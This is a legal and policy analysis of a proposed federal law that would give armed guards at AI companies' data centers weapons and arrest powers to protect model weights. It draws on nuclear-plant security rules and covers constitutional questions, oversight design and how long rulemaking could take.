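The Commission already lets a plant base its training plan for enhanced weapons on the standards of recognized firearms organizations, state academies, or federal centers run by Homeland Security, the Energy Department or the Defense Department. AI companies could begin training guards at once under this wording. The guards would learn to shoot and make arrests but would learn nothing about server halls, storage devices or authorized couriers.

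An agency standard could cover those subjects, although guards would have to wait for the agency to write it. A performance standard gives companies the most freedom but needs the most inspectors, because someone outside the company has to run the test. A practical law would use the borrowed standard for the first two years and an annual government test after that.

Fitness-for-duty rules require nuclear plants to test workers at random for drugs and alcohol. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would lower the testing rate for most employees but not for those with critical safety or security functions. An AI law could likewise require random tests for armed guards and leave the testing of engineers to company policy.

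### The supervising agency, incident reports, revocation and expiry

The Department of Homeland Security could supervise the guards because it already oversees contract guards at federal buildings. The Energy Department has more experience with protective forces trained to defeat an armed attack. But it is seeking AI companies as tenants on its land, so it might hesitate to suspend the guards of a company it wanted to attract.

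Congress might prefer a commission whose members the president could not easily fire, to keep a president from granting powers to friendly companies and refusing them to others. The Supreme Court made such a commission much harder to create in June 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against laws that protect the heads of such agencies from being fired. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin 2026) raises the possibility that the agencies themselves are now unlawful if Congress meant them to be independent. A new commission would therefore offer little independence and invite a lawsuit. Written standards for each decision that courts could enforce would do more to prevent favoritism.

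For incident reports, Congress could choose between two levels of detail:

- Serious incidents only: "A company must report every shot a guard fires on duty, and every lost weapon, within 24 hours."
- All uses of the powers: the same wording, plus "and every arrest or detention, and the Secretary must publish the totals each year."

The shorter list would save paperwork but miss the most likely abuse, which is holding employees or protesters without good reason. The longer list would not be burdensome at a site whose guards might go years without detaining anyone.

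The Commission has given itself broad power to suspend or revoke a nuclear licensee's weapons authority for a false statement, a violation or "any other reason that the Commission determines is appropriate." It must then tell ATF, the federal firearms bureau, within three business days, and the licensee may apply again. Similar wording for AI companies would let officials act fast, but it would also let them punish a company for something unrelated to its guards. A narrower version would be "The Secretary may suspend a guard or a company at once for a violation or a danger to the public, and must hold a hearing within 30 days." The Secretary should be able to suspend a single guard over the company's objection.

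An expiry date would make sense for powers that nobody has tried at AI facilities. The usual wording is "This Act expires five years after enactment", but it works only if the agency is ready promptly. If section 161A had carried that clause, it would have expired in August 2010, 11 months after it took effect and five years before the first plant received permission. The five years should start when the Secretary authorizes the first guard.

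### The commerce power

Congress can pass this statute only under a power the Constitution gives it, and the natural one is its power to regulate commerce between the states. Developers sell access to their models across the country and often run them on machines in other states.

Congress's power over interstate commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the original federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there was not commercial activity. Congress then rewrote the ban to cover guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. A guard law is easier to defend because a data center is a business. An unreleased model with no customers is a harder case, so the statute should cover models "used in or intended for use in" interstate commerce, a phrase the federal trade secret theft statute applies to products and services.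 Congress could also rely on its defense powers for models that the military uses.

### Overriding state law without giving orders to states

Valid federal law prevails over state law, but Congress can't order states to pass or keep particular laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress can preempt state law only when it regulates private parties directly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*. A later court order, reproduced in Justia's *United States of America v. State of California et al*, restates that a federal provision can preempt state law only if the Constitution gives Congress the power it is using and the provision regulates individuals, not states.

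The ordinary-firearms wording meets the second condition because it gives a guard a federal right to carry a weapon. "No state may license the sale of rifles to anyone except a covered guard" would fail because it is a command to a legislature. "No state may enforce a weapons ban against a covered guard" falls between the two. In *Murphy*, the Court approved a federal law on airline fares despite similar phrasing, because it read the law as giving airlines a right to set their own prices. A drafter still gains nothing by using phrasing that could invite a challenge.

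Under the same principle, Congress could require the FBI to collect a suspect from an AI facility, but it could not require the county sheriff to do so. The detention clause should therefore require guards to hand the suspect to "a federal officer, or a state or local officer who agrees to take custody." Congress also could not require a state police academy to train a company's guards or a governor to commission them.

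### Public power in private hands

The least settled constitutional issue is how much government power Congress can give to a private company. The modern rule begins with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that these producers' interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would control. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised system in which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change.

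The Court applied that distinction in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC uses a private nonprofit company to help run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set what carriers must pay. The justices upheld the arrangement, six to three, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews the estimates. The FCC rarely changed the estimates, but the Court considered it decisive that they had no force without the agency's approval.

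That test works well for prices but badly for arrests. An agency can review an estimate before anyone has to pay, but a guard deciding whether to arrest someone has only seconds, so the agency can't review the decision in advance.

Lower courts already disagree about private enforcement. In 2020, Congress set up a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to work under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing and enforcing rules for thoroughbred racing. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent three challenges to that law back to the lower courts, according to a Sixth Circuit opinion posted by the State Bar of Michigan. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority was "subordinate to" the FTC and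 lacked the final say.

In June 2026, however, the Fifth Circuit again struck down the private body's enforcement power, according to Foretek (2026), in *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the court reissued its earlier decision and added a part explaining why *Consumers' Research* did not change the result. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the circuits as divided.

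The split matters to AI companies because the Fifth Circuit covers Texas and the Sixth covers Tennessee. Someone arrested by a company's guard in Texas could argue that Congress had handed law enforcement to a private business. The government would have a good answer, because holding one suspect at one building for the police is a much narrower power than enforcing rules across an industry, and contractors' guards have had federal arrest powers since the 1980s. But those guards protect government property under a government contract, while an AI company's guards would protect their employer's property.

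Congress could strengthen its case by having government officials make every decision that can wait. The Secretary would authorize each guard by name, write the rules on arrests, and have the power to suspend any guard. Federal prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges. The statute should also require guards to follow the Secretary's rules when an employer's orders conflict with them.

It would be risky to let a company submit a list of guards who gained their powers automatically if the Secretary did not object within 30 days, because the Secretary might have made no decision about them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar phrase in the FCC's rules, "deemed approved," but it did so because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published its decision.

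A related challenge concerns who chooses the people in charge. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. Berry writes for the Cato Institute, which favors strict limits on government, and courts may not go so far. Still, a statute that let a company's head of security grant arrest powers would be more open to this argument than one that reserved the decision for the Secretary.

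### One guard in three states

Suppose a developer has an office in California, rents a hall in a Texas data center and owns a site in Tennessee. All three hold a readable copy of the developer's newest model. Without its copy, the office would fall outside the contents test, even if the engineers there could reach the weights over the network. A guard company supplies one armed guard who works at each location in turn.

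Today the guard would need California's registration and firearms permit, a commission as a security officer from the Texas Department of Public Safety, and registration as an armed guard with Tennessee's Department of Commerce and Insurance. California also bans magazines that hold more than ten rounds and many semiautomatic rifles that it classes as assault weapons, although gun owners have fought both bans in court for years. Texas and Tennessee have no comparable bans. The federal law on machine guns applies in all three states.

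The table compares the guard's position today with two possible statutes. The weapons-only version uses the ordinary-firearms wording and leaves licensing to the states. The full-powers version adds the arrest wording and NASA's rule on deadly force.

| | Today | Weapons only | Full powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California office | Guns and magazines that state law allows; citizen's arrest | Adds rifles and magazines the state bans; citizen's arrest | Same added weapons; federal arrest power |
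| Texas hall | Most rifles and any size of magazine; citizen's arrest and seizure of stolen property | Almost no change | Same weapons; federal arrest power, open to challenge in the Fifth Circuit |
| Tennessee site | Most rifles and any size of magazine; citizen's arrest | Almost no change | Same weapons; federal arrest power |
| Deadly force at all three | State law | State law | One federal rule, limited to protecting life |

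The differences are clearest when something goes wrong. For example, an alarm might show that an engineer copied the weights onto a drive an hour ago. A guard who didn't see the copying might then meet the engineer at the exit.

In California, the engineer could sue over a citizen's arrest if a manager had in fact approved the copy. Section 40-7-109 of the Tennessee Code has much the same rule.

Texas is different because article 18.16 of its Code of Criminal Procedure lets anyone with reasonable grounds to believe property is stolen seize it and take it, along with the suspected thief, to a magistrate or the police. The guard could probably use that power if the engineer was carrying the company's own drive, but this is less clear if the engineer owned the drive and had stolen only the file. Article 14.01, which lets a private person arrest someone for a felony committed in the arresting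 person's presence or view, doesn't help here.

The weapons-only law would change none of these answers. The guard at the California office could confront the engineer while carrying a rifle that the state bans, but would still have to guess whether the copy was authorized.

Under the full-powers law, a guard in any of the three states could arrest the engineer on reasonable grounds to believe that the engineer had stolen a trade secret. An honest, reasonable mistake would not make the arrest unlawful. The guard would then hand the engineer to the FBI or to local officers willing to take custody.

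If the engineer got past the hall's own guard in Texas and reached the landlord's gate, the guard there could arrest the engineer only if the statute covered landlords' guards and the Secretary had authorized that guard by name.

### How long the rules could take

Even a good statute could be useless for years, as section 161A was while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Attorney General worked out its guidelines. The table lists the dates the Commission gives for each step and applies the same intervals to an AI guard law passed on January 1, 2027.

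| Step | Section 161A | Time since enactment | AI law passed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | September 2009 | 4 years, 1 month | February 2031 |
| First company receives permission | September 2015 | 10 years, 1 month | January 2037 |
| Agency publishes the full rule | March 2023 | 17 years, 7 months | August 2044 |

No developer is likely to be guarding the same model in 2031, let alone 2044. An AI agency might well move faster, as the Federal Reserve did when it issued its police rules in under eight months. But the nuclear delay came partly from small corrections, not from an unusually hard problem.

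One change exempted plants not seeking special weapons from the firearms background checks. The commissioners ordered it in November 2012, but the agency did not propose matching rule changes until September 2015, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History of the Enhanced Weapons Rulemaking*.

Congress could prevent the first delay with a fixed starting date: "This Act takes effect 180 days after enactment, whether or not the Secretary has issued final rules." The statute would then need to include temporary rules. NASA's standard on deadly force, the borrowed training standard and a short list of federal crimes would be enough at first, and the Secretary could approve the first few sites by individual order.

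For the Attorney General's review, the statute could say, "If the Attorney General does not object within 90 days, the Secretary may issue the rules." That would not raise the same problem as automatic approval of a company's list of guards, because a federal official would still have written the rules and decided to issue them. But the Justice Department might miss a mistake in its hurry. The temporary rules should therefore grant only the narrower powers, with detention in place of arrest and no machine guns, so that guards would not have the most dangerous powers until the rules for them were finished.
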